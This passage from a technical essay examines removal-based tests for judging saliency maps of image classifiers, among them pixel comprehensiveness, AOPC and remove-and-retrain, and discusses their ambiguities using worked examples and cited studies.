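*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) argues that conflicts between the two orders are inherent because features share information. In one of its illustrations, which closely resembles map A, the high scores are scattered over the picture, so the remaining pixels are informative and accuracy stays high in both orders. Shared information explains the case in which either patch suffices well, but it does not explain the case in which the model needs both.

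The removal procedure can also make the two orders give conflicting results. Suppose a map's high and low scores are both scattered as fine speckle, and overwriting speckle lowers the model's output by an extra 0.10 at each of the three intermediate steps. This adds 0.06 to both the map's AOPC, where higher is better, and its pixel comprehensiveness, where lower is better. Integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients over a series of images leading up to the input, may be a real example. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) links the steep early fall in the model's output under the method's MoRF order to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that mislead a model. Wu and colleagues found the method best on all three MoRF metrics but worst on pixel comprehensiveness. In the general formula, an effect of this kind looks the same as a real interaction between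 parts of the picture, so the two scores alone cannot distinguish them.

Negative saliency scores are another possible cause. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), switching from MoRF to LeRF order reversed the AOPC ranking of saliency methods. The paper suggests that negative scores contributed to the poor LeRF results on images that the model classified with high confidence. The ceiling on probability could explain this, because removing evidence against a class that already has a probability of 0.99 can raise that probability by only 0.01, while damage from the removal can lower it by much more. The experiment covered one model and one task, and the paper warns against generalising from it.

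### Opposite rankings

In the four-patch cases, one test rates the maps equally and the other ranks the better map first. The tests can also rank different maps first. Shanklin and colleagues prove this for ERASER's measures with a model of four features in which restoring a feature never lowers the score. The model's scores, divided by 20 so that they read as probabilities, are 1.00 for the intact input and zero for any feature on its own. The relevant pairs score 0.35 (features 2 and 3), 0.30 (features 3 and 4), 0.25 (features 1 and 4), and 0.05 (features 1 and 2).

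One explanation selects features 2 and 3, and another selects features 3 and 4. Keeping only the selected features lowers the model's output by 0.65 for the first explanation and 0.70 for the second, so the first does better on rationale sufficiency. Removing the selected features lowers the output by 0.75 for the first and 0.95 for the second, so the second does better on rationale comprehensiveness.

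The proof uses a single removal size, but the cumulative tests reverse as well. In the same model, removing feature 2, 3 or 4 alone costs 0.15, 0.10 or 0.05. Together with the pairs, that is enough to score the full rankings behind the two explanations:

| Ranking, most salient first | Pixel comprehensiveness (low is good) | AOPC (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 1, 4 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

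Shanklin and colleagues argue that requiring an explanation to be accurate leaves open what the explanation claims, and they do not conclude that one of the tests is wrong. A highlighted region can mean that the prediction depends on the region, or that the region is enough to support the prediction. They class AOPC with the tests of dependence, and sufficiency and insertion with the tests of retained support. Pixel comprehensiveness belongs in the second group because it is an averaged form of sufficiency. Which test to use depends on what people want the explanation for. A developer who worries that a sticker on the elephant could fool the classifier needs to know what the prediction depends on, so a MoRF test fits. A LeRF test fits better for a developer who wants to crop photographs before classifying them and needs a region that is enough by itself.

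Their own case study is about credit. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5 independently. A method that splits the joint effect equally gives 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a letter with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of those. If instead an applicant has two factors that each trigger the same penalty, which is applied only once, correcting one changes nothing, so a test that corrects one factor at a time would credit neither. These are the same two interactions as in the four-patch models, and how to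 treat them depends partly on the purpose of the letter.

This advice is harder to apply to most saliency research, because papers usually compare general-purpose methods without a particular use in mind. There is then no reason to favour one claim over the other, so it makes sense to report both tests. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) reports the area over the curve for MoRF and the area under the curve for LeRF, so that a high number is good in both.

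### Subtracting one curve from the other

Many evaluators combine the two orders in a single number. Samek and colleagues, who introduced LeRF as the reverse of MoRF, proposed the area between the perturbation curves:

$$\text{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left[\, f(x_{\text{LeRF}}^{(k)}) - f(x_{\text{MoRF}}^{(k)}) \,\right] \right\rangle$$

where $f$ is the model's score for the class and the angle brackets stand for an average over images. When $f$ is a probability and the steps match, this equals AOPC minus pixel comprehensiveness. In an additive model it is $T - 2\,\text{PC}$, which contains no more information than either test alone.

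The difference gives a random map an expected score of zero for any model and any filler, because a random ranking is as likely as its reverse. In *MambaLIFT*, random maps scored 0.010 and 0.013 on the two networks, and both confidence intervals include zero. With pixel comprehensiveness, the random score has to be measured each time. The difference also cancels any disturbance that affects both orders equally, such as the 0.06 in the speckle example. In both four-patch models, map B scores 0.32 and map A scores 0.

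But the same example shows how much information the difference leaves out. Map B gets 0.32 whether the model needs both object patches or either one is enough. Map A gets zero, the same as a random map, although it correctly puts an object patch first. For the rankings in the table above, the difference is 0.04 in both cases, so they tie even though the two tests favor opposite rankings.

Published comparisons have a similar problem. Su and Luo evaluate BiCAM, their method for Vision Transformers, by subtracting the MoRF area from the LeRF area. Its closest competitor was an earlier method, AGCAM. VOC and COCO are collections of photographs that often contain several kinds of object.

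| Data | Method | LeRF area (high is good) | MoRF area (low is good) | Difference (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | BiCAM | 0.5478 | 0.1654 | 0.3824 |
| | AGCAM | 0.5298 | 0.1607 | 0.3691 |
| VOC | BiCAM | 0.9313 | 0.4686 | 0.4626 |
| | AGCAM | 0.9280 | 0.5010 | 0.4270 |
| COCO | BiCAM | 0.9407 | 0.4997 | 0.4410 |
| | AGCAM | 0.9376 | 0.5235 | 0.4141 |

BiCAM has the higher difference on all three datasets. On ImageNet, it is ahead by 0.0180 in LeRF order but behind by 0.0047 in MoRF order, so its lead comes entirely from LeRF. On VOC and COCO, about nine tenths of its lead comes from MoRF. Su and Luo report that BiCAM significantly outperforms every competitor on every dataset, which is true of the difference but not of the MoRF area on ImageNet. BiCAM keeps negative scores, so LeRF order first removes the patches that count against the class. This may explain the ImageNet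 result, but it doesn't explain the pattern on the other two datasets.

MambaLIFT's lead on VMamba-B, by contrast, comes from the MoRF test. Its difference of 3.81 beats the 3.72 of MambaLRP, an earlier method for the same family of networks. It is ahead by 0.15 in MoRF order but behind by 0.06 in LeRF order, so the LeRF test alone would have favoured MambaLRP. On VMamba-T, MambaLIFT is ahead in both orders, with a difference of 4.16 against 3.88. These results come from filling removed pixels with a mean colour. With a blur instead, the preprint claims only that MambaLIFT is no worse than MambaLRP on VMamba-T and equivalent to it on VMamba-B.

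A score near zero can also be misleading. Gradient×Input, which multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, had a difference of −0.06 on VMamba-B, with a confidence interval that includes zero. By that score, its maps are indistinguishable from random ones. But when the two areas are compared separately, Gradient×Input was better than random in MoRF order (5.89 against 6.02) and worse in LeRF order (5.83 against 6.03). Removing pixels by its ranking hurt the prediction more than random removal did, whether the most or the least salient pixels were removed first. The speckle example and map A in the model that needs both object patches produce the same pattern. The preprint gives confidence intervals only for the differences, so the gaps in the separate areas could be partly noise.

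Samek and colleagues describe the area between the curves as a measure of the saliency method, the model's scoring function and the removal procedure together. A larger gap on a different network or with a different filler is therefore not evidence of a better map.

Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, drops the area and removes pixels until the predicted class changes. The score is the share of the image's signal that has gone by then,

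$$e = 1 - \frac{\lVert x_s \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

where $x_s$ is the altered image at that point and the bars denote the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squared pixel values. A high score is good in LeRF order and a low one in MoRF order. The control is also stricter than random noise. Grabska-Barwińska compares each map with maps that the same method produced for other images, which have the same texture but highlight the wrong places.

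Grabska-Barwińska reports consistent results in both orders, but the procedure cannot guarantee this for every model. If either object patch alone is enough for the model to predict the class, the prediction changes only once both patches are removed. In LeRF order, that happens at the last step for both map A and map B, so the two maps would tie again.

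## What may be concluded from a low score?

A low pixel comprehensiveness score supports only the conclusion that, for one image, one model and one replacement value, the prediction survives when an evaluator overwrites the low-ranked pixels and leaves the higher-ranked ones in place. It does not establish that the discarded pixels are irrelevant, that the retained ones would make sense to a person, that the low-ranked pixels hold no evidence, or that the map is a correct explanation, although people often draw these conclusions.

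Even the narrow conclusion requires the whole removal curve, because the score averages eleven steps. Consider two maps of the elephant photograph, where the intact image gets a probability of 0.90 and the blank one gets 0.05. With map P, the probability stays at 0.90 through 80% removal, then is 0.80 below 0.90 at 90% removal and 0.85 below it at 100%. With map Q, the probability drops by about 0.09 when the first 10% of the pixels are removed and stays there until the last step. Both maps score 0.15, but the top 20% of the pixels in map P keep the full 0.90, while the top 10% in map Q keep about 0.81.

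The restriction to one model matters a lot. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) kept 5% of the pixels in each test image, chosen so that a particular network would still recognise it. That network classified 94.8% of the reduced images correctly. Another network with the same architecture and training data, but a different random starting point, classified only 25.8% correctly. The replacement value also matters. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, the same mask for a photograph of a spaniel gave a probability of 0.93 when the removed pixels were replaced with a blur and 0.34 when they were replaced with grey.

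### Dispensable pixels can still matter

Pixels are *dispensable* if the prediction survives without them while the rest of the image stays. They are *irrelevant* if they make no difference whatever else is visible. Let $I$ be all the pixels, $D$ the discarded ones, and $p(S)$ the probability of the predicted class when only the pixels in $S$ are visible. Then

$$D \text{ is dispensable if } p(I \setminus D) \approx p(I)$$

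$$D \text{ is irrelevant if } p(S \cup E) \approx p(S) \text{ for all } S \subseteq I \setminus D \text{ and } E \subseteq D$$

Pixel comprehensiveness compares ten altered images with the original. A full check for irrelevance would involve $2^{49}$ combinations, or more than 500 trillion, even for an image of 49 patches.

When an image contains the same evidence twice, pixels can be relevant even if removing them doesn't change the prediction. In the earlier photograph of two elephants, either animal was enough. If a map that highlights only one of them gets a low score, a developer might conclude that the classifier ignores the other, then cover the highlighted one and find that the prediction hasn't changed.

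Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, measured how often this happens with VGGNet, a convolutional network from 2014, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. They divided each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid and searched for *minimal sufficient explanations*. A set of patches is sufficient if it keeps at least 90% of the original confidence when the rest of the photograph is blacked out, and minimal if it contains no smaller sufficient set. The search started from the top patches of a saliency map, added one patch at a time and kept only the most promising combinations. For 80% of the photographs, it found a sufficient set of ten patches or fewer, at most about a fifth of the image.

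Many photographs had more than one such set. Shitole and colleagues report an average of about two per photograph when the sets share no patches, and about five when they may share one. However, these averages don't fit the paper's breakdown by photograph. For the widest search without shared patches, one table lists two as the most common number of sets, but the other lists 79% of photographs as having just one.

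The breakdown is the more conservative of the two. In it, 18% of the photographs had at least two completely separate sufficient regions, and 31% did if the regions could share a patch. The true shares could be higher, since the search tried only a small fraction of the combinations.

Duplicated evidence also limits what people can learn from a heatmap. Shitole and colleagues showed 60 engineering students two partly covered versions of a photograph and asked which one the network would classify with more confidence. Students who saw a heatmap from either of two standard methods got 5.3 or 5.4 questions out of 10 right, hardly better than guessing. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that scores with heatmaps did not differ significantly from scores with no explanation. Students who saw a *structured attention graph*, which shows up to three sufficient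 regions and how the confidence changes as patches are removed from each, got 8.6.

The improvement probably came from more than the number of regions. The graph also included the confidence for partial regions, and students could click on an answer to highlight the matching parts. With another 40 students, Shitole and colleagues found that scores fell significantly when they removed either the clicking or the graph structure. The graph without clicking still led to significantly higher scores than the heatmaps.

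Some newer methods, such as SEAMS in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, look for a sufficient set directly. SEAMS optimises a mask for each image to preserve the model's output with as few visible pixels as possible. In photographs of a basket of strawberries or a row of monitors, its masks tend to keep one or a few of the objects and leave out the rest. The preprint presents this as a direct consequence of looking for sufficient evidence, which is a fair defence of the method, but it would still be wrong to conclude that the omitted strawberries are irrelevant.

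*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker et al., 2026) adapts delta debugging, which programmers use to cut a crashing input down to the part that causes the crash. The algorithm splits the network's internal units into groups and switches off one group at a time. If the predicted class stays the same, it discards the group. When it can't discard any group, it tries smaller ones, down to single units. The final set is *1-minimal*, meaning that switching off any one of its units changes the predicted class.

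When several sets of units are each enough for the prediction, the algorithm returns one of them. Suppose an image has four units, and either unit 1 or unit 4 is enough. The algorithm switches off units 1 and 2, finds that unit 4 preserves the class, and discards both. It then discards unit 3 and returns unit 4. If the units were numbered in the opposite order, it would return what is now unit 1. Khadka and colleagues acknowledge this and define necessity locally, so a unit is necessary if the chosen set doesn't work without it. Unit 4 meets that definition, even though removing it alone from the full image wouldn't change the predicted class.

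A set from DD-CAM also differs from the top-ranked pixels of a map with a low pixel comprehensiveness score. The set preserves the predicted class but not necessarily its probability, which could drop from 0.90 to 0.40 as long as no other class overtakes it. The set also consists of feature maps or patch tokens from late in the network rather than pixels. In a transformer, these tokens have already exchanged information, so a retained token can carry evidence from a part of the picture that the map doesn't highlight.

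The distinction between dispensable and irrelevant pixels could matter in medicine. Khadka and colleagues report that, on 1,000 chest X-rays, their compact, single-region maps overlapped the areas radiologists had marked 45% better than the strongest competing method's maps did. Such maps work well for an X-ray with one lesion. If there were two lesions, and either was enough for the classifier, a single-region map could omit one and still get a low score.

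### The retained pixels may look like nonsense

Carter and colleagues call it *overinterpretation* when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each test image, they masked pixels one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal reduced the network's confidence least. This procedure searches greedily for a ranking with the lowest possible pixel comprehensiveness. They kept only the last 5% of the pixels, about 51 out of 1,024, and compared the networks' accuracy on these with that on the full images and on a random 5%.

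| Network | Full images | Chosen 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

The networks were on average 0.012 to 0.035 more confident on the chosen pixels than on the full images, so the drop in confidence at that step of the removal test would be negative. Four people classified 100 of the reduced images with 19.2% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people who see the full images.

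On ImageNet, Carter and colleagues tested an older network, Inception v3, using a faster search guided by gradients. On average, about 9% of an image was enough for 90% confidence. For a photograph of a pizza, the sufficient pixels followed the edge of the plate and the table. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

It is less clear whether these pixels contain real information about the class. Carter and colleagues tested this by training new networks on only the 5% subsets and evaluating them on the subsets of the test images. Accuracy was between 92.5% and 95.0%, compared with 50% to 54% for networks trained on random subsets. They conclude that the subsets contain valid statistical patterns. But the original network's prediction guided the choice of pixels, so their positions alone might reveal the class. Carter and colleagues used the predicted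 class instead of the true one to avoid leaking the answer for misclassified images, but the two are the same for more than 92% of the test images. The result for random subsets is more convincing, because their positions can't reveal the class and 50% is still about five times chance.

SEAMS gives a different result for newer networks. *What Pixels Are Enough?* reports that the SEAMS masks for three Vision Transformers mostly lie on the object. This could mean these networks overinterpret less, but the search is also different. SEAMS crops, rotates and blurs the masked image at random while it optimises the mask, so a pattern that works only in an exact arrangement of pixels is unlikely to survive.

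Carter and colleagues point out that a faithful map should show nonsensical pixels if the model relies on them. Overinterpretation is therefore not a failure of the test, and a low score with an absurd map can be a useful warning about the classifier. In their experiments, sufficient subsets were smaller for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones.

Scores are hard to compare between models because some models need more pixels than others to make a confident prediction. Carter and colleagues found that combining several networks increased both accuracy and the number of pixels needed. Randomly dropping pixels also increased that number. For ResNet20, it raised accuracy on corrupted images from 69.4% to 75.5% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.5 percentage points. A model that needs more pixels will tend to get a higher, and therefore worse, score on pixel comprehensiveness,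 so an evaluator who prefers the model with the lowest score may choose the one that overinterprets most.

### Pixels that count against the class

In a map with signed scores, the lowest-ranked pixels can carry strong evidence against the class. If the sky lowered the probability of "elephant" by 0.10 and the grass raised it by 0.10, removing both at once would leave the probability unchanged, even though each patch had an effect.

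*What Pixels Are Enough?* shows how much this can affect a comparison. The preprint reports a LeRF test on Vision Transformers in which the removed areas were filled with estimates from the surrounding pixels. SEAMS regained the original class probability with about 20% of the pixels visible, and its curve stayed flat as more were added. With signed maps, the probability rose above the original because their removal order eliminates evidence against the class. The table gives the average remaining probability, in percent, for five methods on one of the networks, ViT-B/16 (higher is better).

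| Map | Top 10% visible | Top 20% visible | Average from 10% to 90% visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 74.2 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| DAVE | 56.4 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 51.0 | 75.3 | 83.1 |
| Gradient×Input | 27.5 | 64.8 | 79.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 14.3 | 38.8 | 65.8 |

SEAMS is 46.7 points ahead of Gradient×Input with 10% of the pixels visible, but only 0.6 points ahead when averaged over the full range. Once the visible pixels restore the prediction, showing more pixels changes little, so most of the average comes from steps at which the maps can hardly differ in how well they locate sufficient evidence. The preprint calls this *saturation*.

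Integrated gradients trails SEAMS by 23.2 points at 10% but has a higher full-range average. If the nine levels from 10% to 90% count equally, integrated gradients must average about 89% over the seven levels not shown separately, compared with about 81% for SEAMS. Its advantage therefore comes from the bottom of the ranking, where it puts the pixels that count against the class. Finding those pixels is also an achievement, but it doesn't help someone who wants a small region that supports the prediction.

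Pixel comprehensiveness is an average over eleven steps, only two of which leave 10% or 20% of the pixels visible. Reporting those two steps separately would show differences that the average hides. However, someone has to choose what share of the pixels to leave visible, and a fixed share can penalise a very compact map. On 100 images, extending the SEAMS optimisation from 50 steps to 500 lowered its result at 10% from 79.6 to 73.1. The preprint's explanation is that a longer optimisation makes the mask sparser, so it ranks fewer pixels. The order of the remaining pixels may mean very little.

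The lowest-scored pixels do not always lower the probability of the class. In *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks from Excitations*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2022) produced signed maps for two older networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, and blacked out the most negative pixels in photographs of cats and dogs. On AlexNet, the probability of the correct class rose by about 0.02 when they removed 0.2% of the pixels, but by only 0.01 when they removed 1%. On VGG-16, the probability fell by 0.01 at 0.1% and by 0.08 at 1%. They suspect that the negative pixels for VGG-16 lie mainly on the animal, where removing a pixel also affects the pixels around it.

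Ying and colleagues got a clearer result when they changed the negative pixels slightly instead of removing them. Lowering the pixels' values by 1 on a scale of 0 to 255 raised AlexNet's logit for the class in at least 99.9% of the images. The signs were therefore correct for small changes, at least for AlexNet. The paper doesn't report this check for VGG-16, where the results of removal contradicted the signs.

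To find pixels that carry no evidence, it makes more sense to remove the pixels with scores near zero first, as Ying and colleagues did in their test of unimportant pixels. A small fall in the early steps still doesn't prove that every removed pixel lacks evidence, but it no longer depends on removing the opposing evidence first.

### Completeness and soundness

In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022), Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues treat a saliency map as a proof that the model assigns a certain label. In logic, a proof system is *complete* if it can prove every true statement and *sound* if it can't prove a false one. They argue that tests that keep the top pixels check completeness but not soundness.

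Let $f$ be the model's probability for a label on the full image, and let $g$ be the mean height of the insertion curve for that label on a grey canvas. Apart from thresholds that stop very small probabilities from dominating, the two scores are

$$\text{completeness} = \min\left(\frac{g}{f},\, 1\right) \qquad \text{soundness} = \min\left(\frac{f}{g},\, 1\right)$$

Both should be close to 1, so $g$ should be close to $f$ for every label, including labels that the model considers unlikely. Pixel comprehensiveness is $f - g$ for the predicted class, by the earlier equivalence with the insertion test, and does not measure anything about other labels. When $g$ is no larger than $f$, it equals $f(1 - c)$, where $c$ is the completeness score. The correct ranking of the four-patch elephant photograph has a completeness score of 0.73.

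That omission can hide a serious problem. Gupta and colleagues took a photograph of a bird for which a network gave "bird" a probability of at least 0.99 and "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001. They then optimised one mask for each class. Along the insertion curve, the average probability of "bird" was about 0.90 with the bird mask, but the average probability of "frog" was also about 0.71 with the frog mask. In a photograph of a ship, the corresponding figures were 0.94 for "ship" and 0.18 for "cat". The pixels came from the original photographs, but the positions of the grey areas can also carry a signal. A high score for "bird" is weaker evidence than it seems if the same method can also produce a high score for "frog" from the same picture.

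Soundness also changes what counts as a good score for the predicted class. For a photograph that a network labelled "desk" with a probability of 0.67, two settings of the optimisation gave insertion averages of 0.65 and 0.70. The second map has the better pixel comprehensiveness score, −0.03 against 0.02. By the definitions above, however, the first has a completeness of 0.97 and a soundness of 1, while the second has a completeness of 1 and a soundness of 0.96, so the two are about equally good. Signed maps that raise the probability above its original value would lose soundness for the same reason.

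In defence of the removal test, the bird and ship examples come from masks optimised for a chosen label, and computing a map in a single pass through the network gives less opportunity to exploit the positions of grey pixels. An evaluator can also check soundness by producing maps for unlikely labels and running the same test on them. Gupta and colleagues found that penalising ragged masks improved soundness, as did computing masks at a lower resolution and enlarging them.

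Another safeguard is to score the map on a different network. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, the 10% of pixels that SEAMS chose for a small Vision Transformer preserved an average class probability of 58.8% on that network and 53.6% on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network not used in the optimisation. Most of the result therefore didn't depend on tailoring the mask to one network. However, the 53.6% is less impressive given that a random 10% of the pixels preserved 43.9% on ConvNeXt-Tiny, because scattered pixels make the removed areas easier to estimate.

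### Pixels that only cancel noise

Even a complete and sound map might not identify the pixels that are associated with the class in the real world. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, base this objection on *suppressor variables*, features that have no statistical association with the target but improve predictions by helping the model remove noise from other features. In images, lighting, weather and objects that partly cover the one to be classified can play this role.

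Their simplest example has two features. The target $Y$ is independent of $X_2$, and the other feature is $X_1 = Y - X_2$. A model that adds the two features recovers $Y$ exactly:

$$X_1 + X_2 = (Y - X_2) + X_2 = Y$$

Suppose $X_1$ is the brightness of an animal, $X_2$ is a correction for lighting that the model estimates from the background, and $X_1 + X_2 = Y$, where $Y$ is 1 for the first species and −1 for the second. The model predicts the first species whenever the sum is positive. In one photograph, $Y = 1$ and $X_2 = 3$, so $X_1 = -2$. If an evaluator replaces the background with its average value of zero, the sum is −2 and the prediction is wrong. If the evaluator replaces the animal instead, the sum is 3 and the prediction is still right. The removal test therefore gives a better score to a map that ranks the background above the animal, although the background carries no information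 about the species.

Over many photographs, the map that puts the animal first would do better. If the lighting values are spread evenly around zero, the background alone gives the right answer half the time, and the animal alone gives it more often. But a single low score isn't enough to distinguish these situations. Real lighting affects the animal and the background together, so changing it would leave this model's output unchanged. The removal test changes the animal or the background separately, which can't happen in the data.

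Haufe and colleagues list pixel flipping, the removal of pixels in order of salience, among the methods that attribute importance to suppressors. They argue that three common uses of explanations require important features to be associated with the target: finding faults in models and data, making scientific discoveries, and identifying what to change to get a different outcome. Faithfulness to the model isn't enough for any of these uses. A radiologist might reject a sound cancer classifier because a map highlights healthy tissue, even though the classifier uses that tissue only to correct for variation between patients.

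One could reply that faithfulness isn't meant to describe the world. The model in the example does need the background, because it can fail without it, and a map that hid this would mislead a developer who wants to know what could break the classifier. This reply seems right insofar as the question is how the model responds to altered images. But even if we accept it, a low score doesn't justify saying that the classifier recognises the animal *by* its background.

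An evaluator could help separate the two roles by showing the model only the backgrounds of many photographs and checking how often it predicts the correct species. In the example, the model would do no better than guessing. It would do better with backgrounds that really indicated the species, and with the savannah grass in the elephant example if it relied on the grass.

### What a high score could mean

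A high score is also ambiguous. The ranking may be wrong, the evidence may be spread over much of the image, or the removal itself may have damaged the prediction.

If the ranking is wrong, a search should find a better one. Shitole and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how often the ranking was wrong for VGGNet. The top ten patches from two popular heatmap methods were sufficient for about 50% of the photographs, while their search found sufficient sets of that size for about 80%. So in roughly 30% of the photographs, a small sufficient region existed that the heatmap missed.

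In the search, the remaining 20% of the photographs appeared to need between 11 and 49 patches. A high score may be unavoidable for such images. If ten equal patches each added 0.085 to the probability, every ranking would score 0.425, so the score would not measure the quality of the map. Comparing the map with random rankings helps, because if it scores no better than they do, either it failed to identify the important patches or the patches did not differ in importance.

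A low score can also result from damage caused by the removal itself. In the experiments by Ying and colleagues, a method called Guided Backpropagation did best overall when they removed up to 1% of the most salient pixels, but very badly when they removed up to 10% of the least salient. They suggest that its maps reflect the network's sensitivity to small changes more than the importance of the pixels. Disruption from speckle, as in the earlier example, is another possible cause. Shitole and colleagues found that the choice of filler also affected which regions were sufficient. When they filled the removed areas with a blurred copy of the photograph instead of black, more photographs had a sufficient region of a given size. They attribute the difference to the artificial edges around black patches. Some photographs that seemed to need a large area may therefore have needed a smaller one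 with a different filler.

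## How much of the score comes from the way pixels are removed?

The pixel comprehensiveness score depends partly on images that look little like photographs. Five of the ten altered images are missing more than half of their pixels. At 90% removal, the elephant photograph may show only a head in a large grey field. If the probability of "elephant" falls, the map may have left out evidence that the model relies on. But the probability may also fall because the altered image is an *out-of-distribution input*, one unlike anything in the training data.

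MoRF tests produce equally strange images, but the prediction has usually collapsed before most of the picture is gone. In LeRF tests, a good map is supposed to keep the prediction intact on these images, so the strangest inputs strongly affect its score.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, show how large the effect can be. They overwrote a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value, and the accuracy of a convolutional network, ResNet-50, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images with the same share of pixels overwritten reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still carried most of the information about the class, but the original network couldn't use it.

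*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* illustrates the problem using a classifier with two input features, $x$ and $y$, where $x$ alone is enough to separate the classes. Setting $y$ to zero moves the points into a region with no training data, where the classifier's boundary falls more or less by chance, and accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. An evaluator would wrongly conclude that $y$ was the important feature.

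### Training the model on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues think this objection is usually put too weakly. They argue that, for a particular trained model, there is no doubt that the prediction fell because the evaluator replaced some features, and that a model that handled the altered input better would be a different model.

Hase and colleagues' own objection is that the score is *socially misaligned*, meaning that it conveys a different kind of information from the kind people expect. People expect it to reflect what the model has learned from data about which features count as evidence. But on an input unlike any in training, the model's output also depends heavily on the random initial weights and on settings that the designer chose for other reasons.

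For example, suppose someone trains a language model to classify single words as positive or negative, then tests a word's importance by replacing it with a special mask token. The token never appeared in that training, so the model's output for it is largely arbitrary, yet every word's score depends on that output. In pixel comprehensiveness, the model's output for the blank image is also largely arbitrary. It adds the same amount to every map's score, but the outputs for the nearly blank images before it add amounts that differ between maps.

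As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose showing the model masked inputs during training. Each example appears twice in its training batch, once intact and once with only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, both times with the correct label. On six text datasets, this lowered test accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points. Accuracy on masked inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of replacement for the removed words then made almost no difference.

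Training on masked inputs also affected the explanation scores. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, a random search for the best words to keep gave a rationale sufficiency of −1.5 points for ordinary models and 15.4 for models trained on masked inputs. Lower is better, so the ordinary models seemed much easier to explain. Hase and colleagues attribute such differences to unfamiliar inputs, on which it is easier to find a set of words that pushes the model's confidence to 0 or 1. Unfamiliar inputs can therefore produce scores that are too good as well as too bad. On the other datasets, sufficiency changed only slightly for this search.

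These experiments covered only text. The remedy also can't help a developer explain an existing classifier, because training that classifier on masked images would produce a different one.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues train a new model for every removal level, in a procedure called *remove and retrain* (ROAR). The evaluator computes a saliency map for every training and test image and overwrites the highest-scored share of pixels in each. The evaluator then trains a network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Overwriting the lowest-scored pixels instead gives a least-relevant-first (LeRF) version.

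Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 methods at five removal levels on three datasets and trained five networks for each combination, for a total of 1,350 networks. The result also applies to whole datasets, so it can't show whether the map of a single photograph is faithful.

A more basic difficulty is that the retrained network is not the one the map explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that retraining still gives the better answer, and they support the claim with artificial data. Each example has 16 features, of which only four are informative:

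$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

The label depends on whether $z$ is positive. The vector $\mathbf{a}$ is zero except in the first four places, and $\eta$ and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ are noise, so only the first four features depend on $z$. Hooker and colleagues ranked the features in exactly the wrong order, with the uninformative ones first, and removed them from the top. This is the same as a LeRF test of a perfect ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until 75% of the features were gone and only informative ones were left.

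They treat the early fall as a mistake of the test without retraining, but the formula suggests that the original model really does depend on the twelve uninformative features. The noise $\eta$ affects all 16 features, so a linear model can estimate it from those twelve and subtract it from the other four. The twelve are suppressor variables, like the background lighting in the earlier example of the two animal species. The retrained model has learned to classify without them. Retraining is a good way to find out how much information about the class is left in the pixels, but pixel comprehensiveness is meant to test what one particular model depends on.

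Retraining also lets the new model learn from the pattern of removed features instead of the features that remain. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* reports a case with recordings of computer mouse movements, half of which had an artificial change at a known place. An explanation method called VIBI selected a few points from each recording, and a predictor trained on these selections reached 97% accuracy, even though none of the selected points lay in the changed part. The predictor had apparently learned to recognise the class from VIBI's choice of points.

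### How the shape of a mask gives away the class

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) analyze this leak in detail in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose a classifier is trained to detect whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, and the evaluator paints over the marked pixels. A retrained network can still get every answer right from the position of the hole, so the good map gets a terrible MoRF score.

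They describe the general case with *mutual information*, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels the evaluator removed, and $x'$ the image after the holes have been filled. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side is what a retrained network can learn about the class from the filled image. The first term on the right is the information in the surviving pixels, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third is what the mask would add for someone who has already seen the filled image, and it offsets the second. If all the holes have the same colour, anyone can see the mask in the image, so the third term is close to zero and does little to offset the information leaked by the mask's shape.

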